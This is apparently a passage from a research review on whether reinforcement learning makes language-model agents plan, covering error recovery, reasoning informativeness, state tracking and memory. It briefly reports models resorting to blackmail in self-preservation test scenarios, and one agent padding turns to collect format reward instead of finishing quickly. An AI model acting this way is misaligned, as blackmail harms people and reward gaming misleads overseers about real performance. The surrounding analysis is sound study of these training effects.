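| After an inserted error | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from there, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
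| Success from there, base model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The result was similar for errors that the models made themselves. Zhu and colleagues took 191 attempts that contained a failed tool call and had both models choose the next action from that point. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the base model 27.2%. The trained model's advantage also appeared late in attempts, when there had been more opportunities for error.

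This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that GRPO taught these models to plan, but both measures of quality can count a good choice as a bad one. Programs are scored on their immediate test results, so a rough draft submitted to find out which tests fail counts as a bad choice even if it helps later. The FrozenLake values are calculated as if the model will play perfectly after the move being scored. For a model that sometimes makes mistakes, a longer route away from the holes can be better than the shortest one. GRPO rewards what works given those mistakes, so part of the apparent decline in the quality of choices could be caution.

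### How recovery raises success without better first choices

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly at each step of a ten-step task. It recovers from 40% of these errors, and any error it doesn't recover from causes the attempt to fail. Each step then has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 chance of ending the attempt, so the model finishes with probability 0.94^10, or about 54%. If training raises the recovery rate to 70% without improving the model's first choices, the risk at each step falls to 0.03 and the success rate rises to 0.97^10, or about 74%.

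The calculation so far has allowed as many extra turns as recovery takes. If the turn budget is exactly ten and every recovery needs at least one more turn, only attempts without a slip succeed. Both models then finish 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time, so training no longer improves the score. Scores under tight budgets in Zhu and colleagues' experiments roughly follow this pattern.

Halving the slip rate to 5% while leaving recovery at 40% would also give 74%, so a success rate alone can't show which of the two changed. Training doesn't always improve recovery. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Reinforce++, another policy gradient method, made fewer execution errors but recovered from them about as often as before. A method designed to teach recovery raised the recovery rate by only about 2.5 percentage points more. The pattern Zhu and colleagues found may therefore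 depend on the tasks, the algorithm and what counts as an error.

Agents succeed more often when they recover from all their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 attempts that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the attempts where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. The success rate was no higher with partial recovery than with none, as one would expect if a single unrepaired mistake usually ruins an attempt. Easier tasks may allow both more recovery and more success, so these figures don't measure the effect of recovery itself.

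Small differences in recovery lead to large differences in success on long tasks. Over 100 steps with the same 10% slip rate, the model with 40% recovery succeeds in 0.2% of attempts and the model with 70% recovery in 4.8%. With 128 attempts at each task, their scores are 23% and nearly 100%. The second model has become better at something the first already did 40% of the time, but under pass@128 this improvement can look like a new ability that the first model mostly lacks.

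Men and colleagues object to pass@k on similar grounds. They don't take GRPO's gains on long crafting tasks as proof that it raised the limit of what the model could do, because the base model might already have been able to solve those tasks, though rarely. If so, task length may explain much of the contrast between Yue and colleagues' results on maths problems and Zhu and colleagues' results on interactive tasks. The base models had nearly reached their limits on the maths problems after a few hundred attempts, but may have been far from them on the longer tasks.

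This objection makes the question meaningless if taken too far. Unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it would eventually solve every task with unlimited attempts. Zhai and colleagues define the limit of a model's ability as what it can solve in unlimited attempts, but they have to measure it with 64. For practical purposes, a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts can't do the task, and training that raises this to once in 20 is a useful improvement, although it doesn't show that the model looks ahead.

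### A trained model's preference for its own attempts

Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation of how training can improve whole attempts without improving single actions. They suggest that training makes the model better at combining ordinary actions into long, successful sequences. They recorded attempts at command-line tasks and calculated how much more probable each was under the trained model than under the base model. The difference in natural log probability reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the base model's. Yet the base model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own.

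That may be true, but the figure of 228 is weak evidence for it, because almost any training would produce a preference of this kind. Averaged over all the attempts that a trained model generates,

E[log P_trained(attempt) − log P_base(attempt)] = KL(P_trained ‖ P_base) ≥ 0

The environment's replies cancel out because they have the same probability whichever model is acting. The average is positive whenever training has changed the model's output, even if only in wording, and it tends to grow with the length of the attempt. Restricting the comparison to successful attempts changes the average but doesn't remove the bias.

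Changes in wording alone could produce a difference this large. If training only taught a model to start every turn with a phrase that the base model uses half the time, each turn would add ln 2, or about 0.69, and 50 turns would add 35. Seven such preferences per turn would add 243, more than the figure for the real model. The calculation covers the written reasoning as well as the commands, so wording could change in many places. Zhu and colleagues also compared attempts of similar length and still found a large difference, which helps to rule out length as the cause, but not style.

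Yue and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from a related measurement. A base model gave low perplexity to a trained model's answers to two contest problems, and they took this as a sign that the base model was already capable of the reasoning. The two findings are compatible because perplexity is a per-token average. A total difference of 228 spread over 10,000 tokens would make the base model's perplexity only about 2% higher than the trained model's. Neither measurement shows whether a model compared possible actions before choosing one.

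### Is recovery a kind of planning?

Recovering from an error is planning if the model works out where the available actions lead and picks a new route. Coping with an unexpected state may even be better evidence of planning than following a familiar route. The FrozenLake result looks promising because the trained model's moves after an error had better long-term value and weren't just different from the move that failed.

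On this version of FrozenLake, however, undoing the last move works as well as any plan when an inserted error takes the character farther from the goal. Suppose the character was d steps from the goal before the error. The new square must be d + 1 steps away, since the character can always step back. Stepping back puts it d steps away again, and no other move can bring it closer than that. A model can follow this rule without predicting anything about the holes ahead.

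The same habit would be useless at ordinary states, where there is no mistake to undo, so a model that had learned it would show roughly the pattern that Zhu and colleagues found. A model that planned from the current map should choose equally well from a given square on the ice whether or not the character got there by mistake. The squares reached by mistake may also be easier or harder than the others, which could explain some of the difference. In the programming task, a model could often undo a mistake by going back to an earlier version of its program, if it can still see one.

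*When to Intervene?* provides weak evidence that agents reuse specific fixes. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Some types may be easier to fix, but a gap this large would be less likely if agents worked out each recovery from scratch.

A better test would use mistakes that can't be directly reversed but still leave a way to win. In Sokoban, a player who pushes a box one square too far has to walk round to the other side and push it back, which takes several moves and may be impossible if a wall is in the way. If a trained model recovered from such mistakes better than its base model within a tight turn limit, it would be much more likely to be looking ahead.

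### Training for better first choices

Standard GRPO rewards an indirect route as much as a direct one, so a large turn budget puts little pressure on the model to make good first choices. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of increasing that pressure.

The first was to reward single actions. On FrozenLake, they used the exact value of each move as a process reward, and the trained model then kept its advantage when turns were scarce. Feng and colleagues' method, which compares actions taken from the same recurring state, also worked well there. With a quarter of the turns, its success rate in eight attempts was 38.4%, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 30.3% for the base model. It improved choices at ordinary states as well as after errors.

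Both approaches are hard to apply to realistic tasks, because nobody can calculate the exact value of a tool call and two attempts at a programming problem rarely pass through the same state. Feng and colleagues' method didn't consistently improve single actions on the programming task. A strong language model used as a judge didn't reliably score individual steps across the tasks.

The second way, called BudgetMix, was to vary the turn budget during training. For each group of attempts, it picks a budget between 10% and 100% of the maximum and tells the model the budget. The reward still depends only on success, but a model with few turns can't get it by wandering off course and recovering. With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised the GRPO model's score from 28.7% to 37.6% on FrozenLake and from 29.2% to 38.1% on programming. With all the turns, it scored one or two points higher than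 standard GRPO.

BudgetMix also improved the model's choices at ordinary states, where standard GRPO had not. Reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward can therefore improve first choices in a stateful environment, if the training conditions make those choices matter. The negative result for standard GRPO thus seems to come more from generous turn budgets than from a limit of the method.

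A model could still make better first choices without planning. It couldn't rely on memorised routes, because the test maps differ from the training maps, but a rule such as "step towards the goal unless there is a hole in the way" would improve its scores at many states. Zhu and colleagues' method could test for this quite easily by comparing the models only on squares where the best move leads away from the goal.

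## Whether the model's written reasoning responds to the situation

Comparing moves at identical states leaves out the text that many models write before each move. That text may not influence the move, even when it looks like planning. For example, a model in the corridor could write "the near door leads to a closet and would use up the key, so I'll walk on" and then walk on, without that sentence having affected its choice.

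The map stays in the prompt while the model writes, so the model can choose its command directly from the map, regardless of its written reasoning. An outcome reward doesn't prevent this. GRPO credits every part of a successful attempt equally, so irrelevant reasoning becomes more likely whenever good moves follow it. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports a single-turn example in which GRPO improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the model's reasoning agreed with its answers less often.

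A written plan can guide action only if the text depends on the situation and the action depends on the text. Researchers can test these two dependencies separately.

### Varied wording that carries no information

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied the first link. They use the term template collapse for reasoning that varies in wording but no longer depends on the situation. Let X be everything the model has read when it starts to reason on a given turn, and let Z be the reasoning it writes. Then

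H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the entropy, or variety, of the model's reasoning across all situations. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the model reasons about the same situation repeatedly. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(X;Z), which here measures how much a reader can learn about the situation from the reasoning. Men and colleagues used the same quantity to separate planning patterns from recipes.

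Suppose the corridor has two equally common layouts, with the exit behind either the far door or the near door. One model picks at random from four stock sentences, such as "I should study the map and choose carefully", regardless of the layout. A second model has two sentences for each layout. When the exit is behind the far door, they are "The far door leads out, so I'll save the key" and "I'll walk past the closet". When sentences are equally likely, their entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number.

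| Model | Total variety | Variety for one map | Information about the map | Layout guessed correctly from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentences | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Sentences about the map | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

Researchers often monitor training by tracking how much a model's reasoning varies for a single prompt, and by that measure the first model looks healthier. The measure can detect the echo trap, in which the wording stops varying, but not template collapse.

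A partial collapse also lowers the mutual information. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model replaces a share α of its reasoning with text that doesn't depend on the prompt, the mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its former value. If the second model wrote stock sentences half the time, its reasoning would carry at most half a bit of information about the map.

### Asking which board the reasoning came from

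Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of prompts and several pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for each. For every piece, they calculate the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch. They count a hit when the reasoning is most probable after the prompt that produced it. If the reasoning carries no information about its prompt, hits occur only by chance, at a rate of 1.56% with 64 prompts or 12.5% with eight, the number of prompts per batch in the main training runs.

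A second version gives a continuous score, which is the log probability of the reasoning after the right prompt minus its log probability after an average prompt. A score near zero means that the prompt makes little difference to how likely the reasoning is.

In runs without any countermeasure, the hit rate began to fall well before the success rate did, while the variety for a single prompt stayed high. Some runs had low mutual information even though their formatting stayed nearly perfect.

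Across runs with different training settings, the continuous mutual information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign, but a correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and some of it may come from a filtering method used in only some of the runs. That method raises both mutual information and success, which would produce a correlation even if the reasoning did not improve the model's play.

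The matching test is also easy to pass. With eight boards in a batch, a single detail copied into the reasoning, such as the player's coordinates, can be enough to identify the right board. From the second turn on, the prompt includes the model's earlier reasoning, so a repeated phrase could also identify it.

### How training could erase the dependence

Wang and colleagues blame a weak reward signal. Each update has a task part, which favours better-rewarded attempts, and a regularization part, which doesn't depend on reward. Regularization here means the KL penalty and an entropy bonus for keeping the output varied. They prove a limit on the task part for a prompt x:

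size of task part ≤ √Var(R | x) × C

Var(R | x) is the variance of the reward across attempts at that prompt, and C depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect its output. If four of eight corridor attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5. If one succeeds it is 0.33, and if none do it is zero. If C is 1 and the regularization part of the update has size 0.1, regularization makes up at least 17% of the update in the first case, at least 23% in the second and all of it in the third. This limit on the reward part of the update applies when rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide them, which stops the reward part from shrinking as the rewards become more similar, but can magnify noise when they barely differ.

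To check the idea, the researchers sorted prompts by reward variance and measured both parts. The task part grew with the variance, while the regularization part stayed about the same size.

It is less clear that regularization makes the reasoning generic. The KL penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, where its reasoning may well have depended on the board, and *RAGEN-2* also proves that a model close enough to its base keeps a similar level of mutual information. An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, because it rewards varied wording on each board without rewarding differences between boards. But one comparison is hard to reconcile with regularization being the cause, because mutual information held steady in runs that used either kind of regularization as a remedy and fell sharply in the run without a remedy.

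The evidence for the role of reward variance is stronger. Wang and colleagues ranked the Sokoban boards in each batch by reward variance and trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on a different quarter of the ranking. The copy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles and scored 0.95 for mutual information, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the copy trained on the lowest-variance quarter. Boards where every attempt earns about the same reward may teach the model little about anything, including reasoning.

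### Filtering out uninformative boards

The remedy refines the filter in *RAGEN*, which discarded a fixed share of the boards, starting with those whose results varied least. The new filter keeps boards in order of reward variance, highest first, until they account for 90% of the total variance, so it discards more boards when fewer are informative. If eight boards have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 10, and the program trains on only the first two.

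The next table gives the best success rate during training without and with the filter. The agent slips on only 2% of moves in this version of FrozenLake, so the scores are much higher than in RAGEN.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% |
| 3 billion, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% |
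| 7 billion, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% |

The gains on Sokoban are substantial, but their size is uncertain. With the 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, the gain was 16 percentage points in one comparison and about 11 and 20 in two others. On FrozenLake, the filter often did not help. With GRPO, reward variance differed little between boards, so the filter could not clearly separate uninformative boards from the rest and discarded useful data.

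Tests of other filters on Sokoban with the same model show that responsive reasoning and success can be only loosely connected. The hit rates are from the matching test at the point in training when success peaked.

| Filter | Success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 54% |
| Reward variance, keeping 90% of the total | 38% | 84% |
| Reward variance, keeping boards above a fifth of the highest | 45% | 36% |
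| Length of the output | 16% | 91% |

The most successful model here had the least recognisable reasoning, and the model with the most recognisable reasoning did no better than the unfiltered one. These results may come from single runs, but they fit the distinction between text that matches the board and text that helps the model succeed on it.

When different situations call for different plans, a written plan has to change with the situation. The correct door differs between the two corridor layouts, so a sentence the model writes in both can't be its plan, though the model might still hold a plan in its internal activity. Text that changes with the situation isn't necessarily a plan either. A model that writes "the map shows the exit at square 5" and then unlocks the near door would pass the matching test every time, even though it has only described the map and hasn't predicted what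 its move will do.

### Telling a model to plan

A more direct approach is to ask the model for plans and see whether reinforcement learning makes them useful. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues did this in *Learning When to Plan* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter model in Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures, and earns reward for 22 achievements, the hardest of which is mining a diamond. On each turn, the model could write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one, which stayed in its prompt.

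Some copies of the model were first fine-tuned (SFT) on 1,024 games played by a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote plans every 2 to 12 steps. Others were fine-tuned on the same games with the plans removed. Reinforcement learning used PPO. Scores are fractions of the maximum reward.

| Training | Without plans | With plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| SFT only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
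| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without SFT on plans, the model did worse when told to plan. It wrote about 10,800 tokens on average, compared with 1,700 for the planning model with SFT. Constant replanning may be part of the problem. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. In a separate graph-search game, it backtracked most often when it planned constantly.

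Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the base model can't learn to plan effectively through reinforcement learning alone. One small model in one game isn't quite enough to establish this, but the result matches the one from the crafting world, where GRPO strengthened routines the model had already learned from examples. Much of the benefit of plans was also present before reinforcement learning began, since plans added 0.057 after SFT and 0.089 after both stages.

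The plans improved only slightly. Another language model judged that the trained model completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% before reinforcement learning, and that 41% of its new plans were justified replacements, up from 35%. That leaves at least 39% of plans that the model neither finished nor replaced for a good reason. In one failure, the model correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe with iron and a furnace, collected the iron, and then tried to make the pickaxe with no furnace within reach.

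In another experiment, the researchers penalised the model for every token of plan text. It wrote plans less often and kept them shorter, and its score barely changed. The researchers suggest the model had internalised its planning, but it may equally have learned good habits that made the plans unnecessary.

The best evidence that plan text can affect actions comes from plans written by a person, who watched the game and supplied instructions such as "go east and look for iron" and, later, to place a crafting table with a furnace nearby. After about 20 attempts, the model trained in both stages mined a diamond, which no model managed by itself. It also followed such plans more reliably than the model trained with SFT alone. But the person did the planning, so the experiment tests only whether the model can carry out a plan.

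Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 attempts by programming agents and found that a poor plan in the instructions hurt performance more than having no plan.

### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses its own reasoning by altering that reasoning just before the model acts. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a simulated file system where an agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They stopped saved attempts partway through and gave the model different text before its next command. The figures below show how often an 8-billion-parameter model broke the rule when it tried to move or delete a file.

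| Text before the command | Attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% |
| Reasoning from a different attempt | 82% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% |

The test with dots rules out that extra text helps regardless of its content. In a sharper test, Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. The model never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for that version. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the unlocked file (45). A 9-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, although swapping its reasoning made little difference when the lock had changed since the start.

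So the written reasoning can control the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar effect from transplanted reasoning, though the effect weakened as the model became more settled on an action. Reasoning doesn't control actions this way in every model. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examined a robot-control model trained with reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of the model's actions, but correcting or reversing particular claims didn't change the actions in the intended direction.

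Even a successful swap doesn't show that the model planned, because the reasoning usually ends by naming the next command and the model may just copy it. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks, the move changed in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the command named at the end, even when the edited statements no longer supported it.

Few such tests compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, but *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one. The researchers used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two ALFWorld actions, then inserted a plausible argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases and the trained model in 28.25%. When the trained model had to choose without writing any reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.50% to 80.75%. Training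 thus made the model much harder to mislead, and most of its good choices didn't need written reasoning. However, the model was judging pairs of actions rather than playing the game.

A test of planning should alter the consequence the model predicts. In the corridor, a tester could cut the model's reasoning off after "the near door leads to a closet" and change "to a closet" to "out". The tester would then have the model finish its reasoning and choose a command many times, with and without the change. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use this kind of resampling in *Thought Branches* to measure how much a sentence matters. They found that when models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision.

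If the altered prediction made the model unlock the near door much more often, that would show that its choice depends on where it expects the door to lead. Also running the test on the base model would show whether GRPO created or strengthened that dependence. The map should stop showing what lies behind the doors once the model has read it, because a model that can still see the closet may notice the false prediction and correct it.

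## Tests that separate planning from tracking state and remembering

An agent in the corridor can predict correctly where both doors lead, choose the far one, and still fail to get out. Suppose the environment prints the map only on the first turn and afterwards reports only whether each command worked. The agent might lose count of its steps and use the key on the near door. It might forget which door the map marked as the exit, or write *left* when it had planned to go *right*. None of these is a planning mistake, but each can lower the success rate as much as a bad plan would.

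A purely reactive agent, which picks each move from the current observation alone, can also succeed without planning. In the original corridor, where every observation includes the full map, it only needs the habit of carrying the key to the marked exit. Whenever the observation shows the whole state, as in Sokoban and FrozenLake, some reactive rule does as well as the best plan, though it may be too complicated for a model to learn. Memory can also make little difference for much stronger models. *Embo-Harness* (2026) had recent frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra choose actions directly and found that they performed comparably without past observations in the prompt.

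### Execution with a supplied plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removes planning from the task by giving models the plan, as a series of words, and all the knowledge they need, in a dictionary. The dictionary assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If *apple* is worth 12 and *chair* is worth −30, the correct totals are 12 after the first word and −18 after the second.

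The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no search or outside knowledge. A model can therefore complete longer tasks without being any better at planning, either because it is larger or because reinforcement learning has made it more reliable at each step.

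As with recovery from errors, small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add each new number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look up the number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is managing the state.

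Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The model only had to update the previous total correctly, so inheriting a wrong total didn't count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too were less accurate after a history with errors.

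Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on didn't show self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the prompt. But their prompts also leave out the reasoning from earlier turns, and cutting old turns from the prompt helped models without reasoning too, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning made the difference. Self-conditioning also complicates the tests with inserted errors, because a model that is less affected by past mistakes will recover better even if its foresight hasn't improved.

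### State tracking in newer models

Models can carry a plan much further when they write out their reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Both models are from 2025. Tests from 2026 also show weaknesses in tracking state, though on different tasks.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, on arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Accuracy dropped by about 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones. Some of these failures may have little to do with losing track of state, since models often stopped early or gave no answer, and long chains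 of multiplication and division produce numbers that are hard to work with.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) asked seven frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to simulate an environment. With reasoning on, they predicted the resulting state correctly 99–100% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 19–25% when it changed something. An agent that relied on such predictions would often misjudge its plans.

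Two other results come closer to separating tracking from search. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located the first error in each of 5,318 faulty written searches. About 92% of these errors occurred when the model had to say whether a state was new or already visited, and it almost never chose the wrong state to expand next. But that choice follows a fixed search procedure, so it doesn't require judging which route looks promising. *PetriBench* (2026) classified 2,960 failures and found that more reasoning effort was associated with fewer errors in search and higher-level reasoning, but the association was weaker for simple bookkeeping errors.

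Models released in the second half of 2026 still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a program that lets it run and revise code. A score on long tasks can therefore reflect the surrounding software as well as the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes this problem as unsolved.

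### Learning what to remember

If a model has to discard most of what it sees, choosing what to keep is an action with delayed consequences. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to make this choice. The model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and whatever it leaves out is gone. It then answers a question from the memory alone. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, write the loop as

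M_t = f(C_t, M_{t−1}, q), and at the end, answer = f(M_T, q)

where C_t is the current chunk, M_t the memory after it, q the question, T the number of chunks and f the model. The only reward is for a correct final answer. Training uses a variant of GRPO, so every memory update in an attempt gets the same credit.

After training on documents of at most about 60,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 81% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 memory updates. A model using the same loop without this training got much worse as documents grew longer. This is the most useful comparison because an ordinary model can't fit the longest documents in its prompt.

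The gain can't come from the storage format alone, since the untrained model had the same instructions and the same memory limit. Reinforcement learning must have changed what the model writes in its memory, how it uses the memory, or both. To find out which, researchers could give the trained model's memories to the untrained model and see whether it answers as well as the trained model does.

It's less clear that the model learned to anticipate what it would need. It sees the question while it reads, so it could do well by keeping anything that resembles the question. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the question is in which New York city a film's director is based. The 14-billion-parameter model first noted an unrelated Swedish production team based in New York. It kept this note and added the right facts when they appeared.

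The same behavior can make the model lose a fact it needs. Another question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The document gives the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services long before it mentions that Warrier worked there. When the model added Tata to the end of its memory, it had already filled the memory with the headquarters of unrelated companies, including a pizza chain. The length limit cut off the Tata entry, and the model later answered wrongly.

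Yu and colleagues also placed one group of key facts at the start of the document and the other at the end. Accuracy didn't fall, so the model can keep a fact through many updates. A harder test would vary the order of the facts within each question. If the Warrier fact comes first, the model can use it to look for Tata, but if the Tata fact comes first, the model has to keep it before anything in the text shows whether it will matter.

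In *mem-agent*, Tekparmak and Kaya (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to manage a folder of notes about a user. The model writes Python code to read, create and edit the files. Another language model judged whether the trained model's answers and edits were correct, and smaller rewards encouraged the right format and checking the user's file first. In early runs, a different model used all eight turns because eight well-formatted turns earned more reward than solving the task quickly. Tekparmak and Kaya fixed this by lowering the format reward with each turn, penalising late turns and doubling the reward for success.

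The trained model got 42 of 56 test tasks right, compared with 22 for the same model before training.

| Task | Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a fact | 22 | 10 | 19 |
| Update the notes | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask for clarification | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Retrieve while withholding private details | 12 | 9 | 11 |

The biggest change was in updating notes, and it seems to be mostly a matter of learning to use a storage system. The prompt already specifies which kinds of facts to save and how to name and link files, and each update task supplies the new information. Claude Opus 4.1, a far larger model, also failed all 11 update tasks, which suggests that the difficulty lay in this particular system. The test does check that the model can find the updated fact again in a separate attempt, but the model never has to decide which of many observations a later task will require.

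### Planning in advance and acting step by step

Memory can't help an agent that never observes the results of its actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compares writing a whole plan in advance with choosing one action at a time. Its 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, include stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A hidden formal model checks every action's preconditions. For instance, a robot's gripper must be empty before it can pick up a ball.

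At each step, the step-by-step agent can either take an action or call a tool that shows the task, the rules or the current state. An action with an unmet precondition ends the attempt. The best agent that planned in advance, GPT-4o with written reasoning, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks. The best step-by-step agent, also built on GPT-4o, solved 40%.

The environment didn't cause the gap, because acting step by step shouldn't have been a disadvantage. An agent could use four tool calls to get all the information an advance planner receives, then write the same plan and carry it out. If the shortest plan has L actions, the agent's call limit is at least the larger of 3L and 20, which left room for every successful advance plan in the study.

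Unmet preconditions ended about two-thirds of the step-by-step attempts at solvable tasks. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. More checking would have exposed many of the errors, but the lack of it can't explain the gap between these agents and the advance planners, which never saw the state change. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the step-by-step agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

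Models that planned in advance also made this kind of mistake. With each prompting method, about half or more of their plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, and few plans contained only possible actions but missed the goal. An impossible action can come from losing track of the state or from putting steps in the wrong order, so the count doesn't distinguish tracking errors from planning errors. The models recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts, which is clearer evidence of weak planning.

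The study tested older models without built-in reasoning, none of which the researchers had trained. *Embo-Harness* found that a separate planning stage took extra time and didn't improve the performance of recent frontier models. Those models may plan adequately as they go, or the tasks may need little planning. Agents that act step by step might also do better in environments such as ALFWorld, where an impossible action doesn't end the attempt.

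### Four controls

Changing what an agent receives is a better way to find the cause of a failure than reading the failed attempt. Researchers often rely on reading. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort failures into seven categories, including planning errors, ignoring an instruction still in the prompt, and losing information that no longer fits there. The model's labels agreed well with a person's on 40 attempts. But an agent that unlocks the wrong door writes the same command whether it planned badly or forgot which door was the exit.

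| Control in the corridor | If success changes | If success stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply the plan:** list the right commands | A rise means the model could follow a route but not choose one | Low success points to errors in execution or tracking |
| **Supply the true state:** print the position, the key and the exit every turn | A rise means tracking or memory was a weak point | Low success points to poor choices or badly written commands |
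| **Hide a needed fact:** show the exit only on the first turn | A fall means the model relied on seeing the fact | The model kept the fact, or never used it |
| **Make an early action irreversible:** let the key break after one use | A fall means the model relied on trying a door and recovering | The model avoided the trap, by foresight or by habit |

Each control should test both the base model and the trained one. Suppose training raises success from 10% to 50%. If printing the true state lifts the base model to 50% and leaves the trained model there, the training mostly improved tracking. If the base model stays near 10%, the next step is to supply the plan. If the base model then catches up with the trained one, its weakness was choosing a plan, and if it doesn't, its weakness was carrying one out. Success with a supplied plan is not evidence that a model can find one. *Out of Support,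 Not Out of Reach* (2026) states this limit for its own theorems on following plans.

Hiding a fact, such as the exit's location, tests memory only if the tester also removes the old observation from the prompt and lets the model carry forward only a short note. The exit's location must change between attempts, or the model can succeed by repeating the same actions. To test whether the model stores facts for later use, the first map could show ten details, only one of which affects the route. A model that has learned only the format of a note will often leave that detail out.

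The irreversible action is the most informative control when the agent can also inspect its environment. Suppose the map no longer shows which of two doors leads out, each is equally likely to be the exit, and a new command, *look*, reveals the answer but takes one turn. If the key breaks after one use, looking first guarantees success, while guessing works half the time. If the key is reusable, trying the near door first is faster on average. It takes four turns if that door is the exit and eight if it isn't, an average of six, while looking first takes five or eight, an average of 6.5.

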